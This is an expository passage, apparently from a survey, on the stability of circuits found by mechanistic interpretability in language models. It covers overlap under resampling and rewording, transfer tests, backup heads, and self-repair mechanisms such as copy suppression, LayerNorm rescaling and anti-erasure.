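Two circuits can also differ because of chance or because of how researchers scored the connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of chance by drawing 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and running the search on each. They also ran it on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between circuits for the John-and-Mary task:

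| Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Resampling alone changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the three models reached it under resampling.

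The columns aren't fully comparable, though. For the two Llama models, the circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, compared with 15% to 22% in the other columns. It isn't surprising that such poor circuits are unstable. Many of the Llama circuits were also tiny, and two circuits with seven connections each that differ in just one have an overlap of only 0.75.

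Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, instead of approximating it with EAP, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce a standard deviation of half the average to a standard error of about 5% of the average, but more prompts would not remove a real difference between two templates.

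The scoring method can matter more than the sample. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search on the same data. On a task about choosing a later year, one version's circuit shared only 3 of 35 connections with the most typical circuit. On the John-and-Mary task, another version's circuit shared 1 of 14. In both cases the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, so comparing their faithfulness couldn't show which was right.

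Some of these differences come from fixable flaws in the methods used to find circuits. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 10 as the corrupted prompt gradually turns into the clean one. It rises by 9 in the first step, where its gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second, where its gradient is 1. Its real contribution is 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 10 × 0.5 = 5. Wu and colleagues devised a method that weights each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives the correct 1. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, their method's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG.

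They also found that the large differences in faithfulness between prompts are partly an artifact of measuring it as a ratio. If the model's preference shifts by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, faithfulness is 1,100%, although the two shifts differ by just 0.10. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can therefore produce extreme scores even when the circuit isn't badly wrong.

For these tasks, the prompt is a real cause of changes in the circuit. Neither sampling nor scoring can easily explain the template clusters. Random noise wouldn't line up with name order or sentence structure, and the clusters appeared with two quite different ways of tracing circuits. In each study, the researchers used the same method for all templates.

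### When rewording matters little

Not every rewording has such an effect. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. They reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In a second version they also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Premise:" to "Statement A:". As a measure of sampling noise, they compared circuits from two random halves of the original data. The table gives the overlap of the top 100 connections:

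| Model and what it grades | Two halves of the data | Reworded | Reworded and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one statement follows from another | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one statement follows from another | 65% | 54% | 43% |

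On average, circuits from two halves of a data set overlap by 65%, those from reworded prompts by 62% and those from relabelled prompts by 42%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording changes a circuit about as much as resampling does. This is true of the averages, but rewording had the larger effect in four of the six rows. Half a data set also gives a noisier circuit than a whole one, so the comparison probably understates the effect of rewording. Changing the scoring method had a larger effect than rewording, with two methods sharing only 42% of their top 200 connections.

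These results are compatible with the template clusters because rewording an instruction leaves the text to be graded unchanged, whereas a new name order or sentence pattern moves the deciding word and changes what comes between it and the answer. The labels may matter because they mark where each part of the input begins. Even after relabelling, the circuits shared at least half of their components, so much of the change was in how those components connect.

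### The same question about a text and a picture

A more drastic change is to replace the text with an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three models that accept both text and images. Each of the five tasks had a text version and an image version, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. They divided each circuit into the parts that act on the data (the list or picture), on the question and on the last token, where the answer appears. After correcting for chance, they found that the text and image circuits shared almost no components at the data, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token.

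It makes sense that pictures and words need different components in the data part of the prompt. The 12% figure for the question part is more surprising, because the question was the same in both versions. Swapping the question parts of the two circuits did little harm, though, and some of the difference between them could again be noise. The circuits were the smallest sets of top-scoring components that reached 80% faithfulness, so a small change in scores can replace one component with another that does nearly the same job. Comparing circuits from two samples of text prompts would show how much of the gap is due to the picture.

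## Whether different circuits carry out different computations

Wu and colleagues find almost no overlap between the circuits GPT-2 small uses for different templates, and they conclude that the model has redundant algorithms, one for each kind of template. They argue that a person can handle every template with a single procedure, so a model that needs several has compressed its training data less than it could. But low overlap alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because a circuit is a list of parts, and two lists can differ even if the model computes the answer in the same way each time. The model may have more parts that can do the job than the search had to keep, so the search could keep different ones for different templates.

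### Two paths that carry the same signal

Suppose a network has two paths, A and B, that bring the same information to the output, and either one is enough for the right answer. A researcher looks for the circuit with ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's activation with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection for good if the output changes by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the search might go like this:

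| Prompts | Change from removing A | Decision | Change from then removing B | Decision | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 0.0009 | Remove A | 0.9 | Keep B | B |
| Rare words | 0.0011 | Keep A | 0.0008 | Remove B | A |

The two circuits have no overlap, although the network treats both kinds of prompt the same way. A difference of 0.0002 in one measurement determined which path survived.

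A cross-condition transfer test can show whether different circuits carry out different computations. The researcher takes the circuit found on common words, ablates everything else and runs it on rare words. In this network the circuit would still work, because path B carries the signal for every word, but it would fail if path B served only common words.

Something similar happens in a real model, GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched it repeatedly for circuits that solve the John-and-Mary task, penalizing the reuse of connections from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits coexist when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take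 over only after an ablation.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The search tried combinations of about 32,000 connections until one performed the task, so it may have found circuits that the full model doesn't rely on. Deleting either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than a coin flip, even though deleting the first removes only 96 of the second's connections. The two circuits aren't fully independent, because either the second needs those 96 connections or connections outside both circuits interfere with it.

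### Copying common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran transfer tests on a much larger scale. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do.

The words in each prompt all came from one of four bands, defined by how often a word occurs in the model's training data. Control prompts used words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Every word was a single lower-case token, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. The copying rule is the same for every band, so a clean algorithm should treat them all alike.

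Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on each of these five conditions, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models. This gave them 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between circuits and their average accuracy:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
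| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches on one band. Circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own.

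One pattern that is not visible in the averages looks like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words kept more connections. They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, and the results support this explanation. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on that task, and the pattern reversed in four of the five models.

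They also looked for a core of connections shared across the circuits for the five conditions. In the largest model, the connections that appear in all five circuits recover only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, which again suggests specialisation. But the connections that appear in at least three of the five recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundant paths would produce this result. Each search drops some useful connections more or less arbitrarily, so many of them are missing from at least one circuit but still appear in three or more.

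Bayat Makou and colleagues then added each band's extra connections to the core shared by all five bands. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. In every model, however, the gain on the connections' own band equals the full difference in accuracy between the core and that band's complete circuit. The added connections may therefore have included some that are shared with some other bands, which would make the gain on the other bands less surprising.

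Another test copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But copying worked best at a late layer, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the copied vector may already contain the finished answer. The test therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same format across bands, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it.

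### Keeping connections that the search discarded

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the search selects only one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps only that connection, but a source-level test keeps all 50 because it preserves every connection from a selected component.

In the largest model, the all-five core scored about 12% accuracy in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, a difference of 85 points. At 97%, the core appeared to outperform the full circuits it came from, which averaged 88%, but most of its accuracy came from connections the search had discarded. In the smallest model, the two tests differed by 22 points.

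Source-level tests are common, and they can make an incomplete circuit look faithful. They also make circuits harder to compare, because two circuits that use different connections from the same heads become almost the same circuit when tested this way.

### A network with two real routes

To test whether the method can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, using a cue at the start of each prompt to indicate which rule applies. Under one rule, the network has to find the query word earlier in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the query word in a memorised table.

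Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks after the first layer did the opposite. This was independent evidence that the two rules used different parts of the network.

In these six networks, circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. When the researchers ran a circuit on the other rule, its accuracy in choosing between the two rules' answers fell to 58%. The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this doesn't show it would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally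 in a pretrained model.

Their main result also covers only one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, word frequency. The transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The search either keeps a connection at every position in the prompt or drops it at every position, so if two bands used the same connection at different positions, the test might miss the difference. It would also miss differences between features inside a component.

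Circuits had a small advantage on their own bands, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this a side effect of resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But the larger models barely work under zero ablation, so there is little performance left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the largest model was larger, at 4.8 points, but not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

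### The same sum in symbols, code and words

Naganna and colleagues varied the form of the prompt rather than the frequency of its words, writing the same calculation in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. The form affects how well models do. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems.

For each of the three formats, the researchers ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the ones most widely shared across formats.

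Naganna and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient by fixing all other neurons in these layers at their average activations. With lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer, addition and subtraction worked almost as well as in the full model. To test whether the shared neurons are necessary, they fixed only those neurons. Performance fell quickly, while fixing an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

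Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers running, but Naganna and colleagues describe earlier work in which the attention connections that deliver the numbers in direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code. The model may therefore extract the numbers differently across formats and use the same neurons only later.

The shared neurons don't always seem to follow the same rules either. For addition, 54% of them belonged to the same families of heuristics in all three formats, compared with 5% expected by chance. For multiplication, 20% did, compared with 2% by chance.

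Naganna and colleagues tried to correct calculations that the model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

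But the copied activations may simply carry the answer. Linear probes can decode the answer from layer 19 onwards in all three formats, and most of the copied neurons are in that range. If the model solves 226 − 68 in code but not in symbols, copying the late activations from the code run could write "158" into the symbolic run regardless of what went wrong there. The random control doesn't rule this out, because randomly chosen neurons would be unlikely to carry the answer.

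The design included a control in which the activations come from a different calculation. If the model then gave that calculation's answer, the neurons would clearly be carrying a finished result. Naganna and colleagues discuss the outcomes for matching calculations and random neurons, but not for this control.

The repairs are therefore good evidence that the formats share neurons for producing the answer, but weak evidence that the model computes the answer in the same way in each format. A better test would be to copy only activations from before the answer becomes readable and check whether the later layers can finish the calculation.

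### Eighty-five circuits in one tiny network

Several explanations may score perfectly on such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

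They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One reason is that the same function can be written as many formulas. "A or B, but not both" is equivalent to "A without B, or B without A", but the intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They counted a match only if changing those neurons always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

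This problem may be less severe in language models, because language tasks have a huge number of possible inputs that could rule out an explanation, while "exclusive or" has only four. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once. But it rose steeply with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

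Uniqueness matters for the claim that a model uses one particular algorithm, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

A transfer test gives stronger evidence when it fails than when it succeeds. If neither of two faithful circuits works on the other's prompts, and repeated searches give the same result, the model probably handles the two sets of prompts differently. If both circuits transfer, the difference in their parts doesn't matter for this behaviour, but they could still use different steps. To check whether they do, researchers also need to swap intermediate results between the circuits, before the model has computed the answer.

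### Which template studies pass the test

Rai and colleagues found no transfer in either direction for 7 pairs of task variants, and these pairs meet the main requirement. Four came from the John-and-Mary task, three from the task about objects in boxes, and none from arithmetic.

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the drop exceeded the noise they measured by resampling the test prompts. This noise estimate doesn't include variation from the circuit search, so the evidence from the seven pairs would be stronger if circuits from repeated searches on one variant transferred to each other. A further analysis partly supports that evidence. The researchers grouped prompts automatically by which connections mattered, without using the variant labels, and found a circuit for each group. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared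 with only two when the prompts were grouped at random.

The pairs with one-way transfer don't pass the test, because one circuit may contain the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers failed on sums of three.

Wu and colleagues base their claim about redundant algorithms mainly on overlap. They also report a transfer failure between a sentence about senators and one about teachers, but it occurred in only one direction, so it doesn't pass the test either. Franco and colleagues compared the signals inside circuits but, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note, didn't test whether the circuits transfer.

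One of Franco and colleagues' own observations supports the objection to relying on overlap. In GPT-2 small, head 2 in layer 3 received nearly the same signal when the right name came second as head 7 in layer 4 received when the right name came first. Researchers comparing only the heads would count this as a difference, although the information is almost the same. The template clusters may still reflect different mechanisms, but to find out, researchers would have to run each cluster's circuits on the other cluster's prompts.

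Swapping only part of a circuit can show where the mechanisms differ. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the circuits a model uses for text and for pictures. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer did little harm, but swapping the parts that process the list or picture caused a large drop in faithfulness. For the same task, then, the model seems to process the two kinds of input differently but handle the question and the answer in much the same way.

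## How other components compensate when one is removed

Some parts of a model do little until a researcher removes another part. Wang and colleagues found such parts while checking their John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. Most kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, so the researchers removed all three known name movers at once to check for others. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

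Wang and colleagues then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, this time with the name movers missing. Heads that had contributed little before now accounted for most of the direct effect. They picked out eight with no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John". Of the two heads that normally lower the score of the right answer, one now lowered it less and the other began to raise it.

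### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

The study used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, the researchers measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and how far that logit fell under resample ablation of the layer. On most prompts and in most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. It should have fallen by at least that much, because ablating a layer also disrupts the input of later layers.

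To find out why, they remeasured the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The larger contribution from attention heads mattered more after ablations of earlier layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

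It is unclear why training would produce this compensation, since a model never loses a layer in normal use. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would make backups useful during training.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the effect as a difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed part's direct effect

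They use resample ablation with unrelated text, so the replacement has a direct effect near zero. The formula then becomes approximately

self-repair ≈ change in the logit + original direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Self-repair is −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, or three quarters of what the head contributed. If the logit rises by 0.3, self-repair is 2.3, which is more than the head contributed. If the logit falls by 3.0, self-repair is −1.0, because later components depended on the head's output and now work less well.

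This measure suits components that write directly to the output. An S-inhibition head works by steering the name movers, so its direct effect is small. If another head partly replaced it, the formula would show a smaller breakdown but no repair.

### Heads that copy more and heads that suppress less

To examine how the name movers influence later heads, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, combined the name movers' output weights with the later heads' query and key weights and tested the result on 141 first names. Once a name mover has copied "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary", so removing the name mover makes them attend to it more and copy it themselves.

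It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. Removing the obvious candidate from the signal, the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", made little difference to most backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda propose that many layers act to reduce the error remaining in the model's current prediction. If so, a name mover's output would both move the name and signal to later heads that the name has been moved. Removing the name mover would also remove that signal, so the next capable head would move the name instead. They support this with the observation that backup heads move names in ordinary text, so these heads do more than replace missing ones. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input. But induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the idea probably applies to only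 some kinds of heads.

The heads that lower the right answer's score work differently. In "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 7 in layer 10 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes continuations such as "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and estimate that it explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The head is therefore a strong example of a building block, although in the John-and-Mary task it seems only to favour the wrong answer.

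Copy suppression leads to self-repair because its strength depends on the prediction it opposes. When the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the signal from the name movers with one from a sentence about other names. The two suppressing heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". When the name movers were ablated, these two heads accounted for 39% of the total increase in later heads' contributions.

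### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Some repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, an operation called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. A head that supports the right answer often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

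new logit ≈ (S / S′) × (old logit − direct effect of the removed head)

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head lowers S from 10.2 to 10. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so LayerNorm has repaired 0.19. If the ratio were 1.06, the logit would rise to 10.07, and removing the head would seem to improve the model's answer.

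Rushing and Nanda tested whether ablating an attention head shrinks S, the factor LayerNorm divides by. They chose a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only LayerNorm can respond, and used the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects. S shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit.

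Across several models, they estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because some raw percentages were extreme, which led them to cap every value between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean full repair on 30% of tokens and none on the others. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is already present in the intact model. In their experiments on true-or-false questions, they found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

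This kind of repair is little evidence about the model's algorithm, since it is a side effect of changing the vector's length. It multiplies all logits by about the same factor, which can widen the lead of "Mary" over "John" but can't restore "Mary" to first place if the ablation has put "John" ahead. Researchers can exclude the effect by keeping S fixed during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest.

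### Neurons that erase less

Late MLP neurons can act much like the copy suppression heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron has nothing to erase and stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

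A few neurons often provide much of this compensation. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. In most of the models tested, the neurons that helped most were ones that normally lowered the right answer's score. Which neurons helped most varied with the prompt. When the researchers removed one head from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

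Erasure of this kind is common in ordinary processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and how strongly it does so depends on that layer's output. This happened in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this correction can't be the general cause of self-repair.

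### How much models repair

Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair after removing single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B, using a broad collection of text. It occurred for many heads in the later layers of every model, so it isn't limited to tasks involving names or facts. On average, though, the repair only partly offset the damage.

Self-repair also varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For the same head in Pythia-410M, later parts of the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

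Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributed to the repair in the John-and-Mary task. When they removed the ten most important name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the repair totaled 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32, other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest. The 0.51 combines backup heads with any neurons that erased less, so it doesn't measure how much work other parts took over.

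They then compared six sizes of Pythia, removing from each model heads with a combined direct effect of about 0.8 logits. To test whether particular heads caused the repair, they repeated the ablation while holding those heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. A negative loss means the model did better after the ablation.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
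|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models lost none of the removed effect, while the three larger ones lost more than half of it. One reason is that the suppression heads in Pythia-12B normally subtract only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in Pythia-410M, so reducing their suppression can restore less. The backup heads in the largest model still help, since holding them fixed raised the loss by 0.30. But the combined contribution of all its remaining heads, apart from the suppression heads, rose by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel, but they have not tested this.

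Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of the removed effect here, whereas Chinchilla, at a similar size, restored about 70% in its middle layers. The Chinchilla experiments removed whole attention layers and used questions about facts, so the task and the size of the ablation may matter as much as model size. It is therefore too early to conclude that large models generally repair less.

Self-repair can also happen when components are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, which cut the heads' direct effect by 1.70 logits. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.54 logits.

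### What single ablations miss

Ranking heads only by the damage from removing them could badly underrate the name movers, which have the largest positive direct effects in the John-and-Mary circuit. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is often manageable, because a circuit search only has to decide whether a part belongs, and a few parts matter far more than the rest. Suppose later parts repair 75% of every loss, and the search keeps any head whose removal causes a loss of at least 0.1 logits. Removing a head with a direct effect of 2.0 still causes a loss of 0.5, so the search keeps it, but removing one with a direct effect of 0.3 causes a loss of only 0.075, so the search wrongly drops it. Such borderline decisions are even less reliable when the amount of repair varies.

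A circuit can also leave out parts that matter only when others are removed, and a faithfulness test won't reveal the omission because the circuit can still match the full model's output. Wang and colleagues built a smaller John-and-Mary circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the right answer's logit. With the rest of the model ablated, the smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's.

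They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares what remains:

incompleteness = | logit difference of the reduced circuit − logit difference of the reduced model |

If either of two parallel routes can produce a logit difference of 4.0 on its own, a circuit that contains only one of them is incomplete. Removing that route reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 but leaves the full model's at 4.0, so the incompleteness is 4.0.

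The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as the name movers. The smaller circuit did much worse on these tests. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, even the larger circuit had an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so it still lacks something that the model can use. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

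*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a more direct way to find backups. It measures how much the effect of removing a candidate grows after the researcher has removed a chosen set of other parts. If removing a head has an effect of 0.1 logits in the intact model but 1.2 without the name movers, the increase of 1.1 marks it as a likely backup. The researcher has to choose the initial set, so the method finds backups only for the removals that someone thinks to test.

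## Whether compensation exists before anything is removed

Self-repair can come from parts that are already active before an ablation, although the term "backup head" suggests a spare that does nothing until another part fails. Copy suppression heads oppose the name movers in the intact model, so removing the name movers also removes that opposition. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one, arguing that the parts that seem to start compensating after an ablation were already responding to the removed part, usually by opposing it.

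### Why one deletion can't settle it

Suppose an early neuron carries a signal that helps the model answer, and removing that signal raises a later part's contribution to the right answer from −0.1 to 0.3. The later part may have switched on because the signal disappeared. Or it may always respond in proportion to the signal, whatever its strength. In this invented example, the switch trips when the signal falls below a quarter of its normal strength:

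| Early signal | Contribution if proportional | Contribution if switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An ordinary ablation experiment compares only the intact and removed cases, and the two columns match in both. To distinguish the columns, a researcher has to gradually weaken or reverse the signal.

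The later part's contribution in the intact model also doesn't show whether compensation is already happening. In the proportional case, the early signal lowers that contribution by 0.4, from a baseline of 0.3 to −0.1. The result is close to zero, so the later part looks dormant even though the early signal is changing its output.

### A scale for interventions

Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal using pairs of statements that differ in one detail and have opposite answers. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 1 on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The midpoint, 2, doesn't favour either answer. They define the dose, λ, as

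λ = (v − m) / ((a − a′) / 2)

where a is the neuron's activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, m their midpoint and v the value the researcher sets. For the Paris statement, leaving the neuron at 3 gives λ = +1 (intact), setting it to 2 gives 0 (signal removed) and setting it to 1 gives −1 (signal reversed).

At each dose, they measured how much a later part supports the right verdict. They replaced that part's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose early signal they had altered by the same amount in the opposite direction. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict is the part's contribution, E. They propose that it follows a straight line:

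E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is a part's contribution when the early signal is gone, and γ is the strength of the part's response to that signal. The proportional column in the invented table has own = 0.3 and γ = −0.4, so when the early signal is at half strength, the contribution is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

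### True-or-false statements in four models

They tested this on versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements that each model judged correctly. They used only the weights to choose which parts to study, keeping those whose output vectors strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". Two thirds of the later parts they studied were neurons, and nearly all the others were directions in the output of attention heads.

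Reversing the signal from just one neuron in Llama, or two in each of the other models, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. Removing the signal would reduce it less, by only about half as much if the response is roughly proportional.

Of the 81 later parts across the four models that could receive this signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues count all 68 as following the law, but this test shows only that a part responds, not that it responds linearly.

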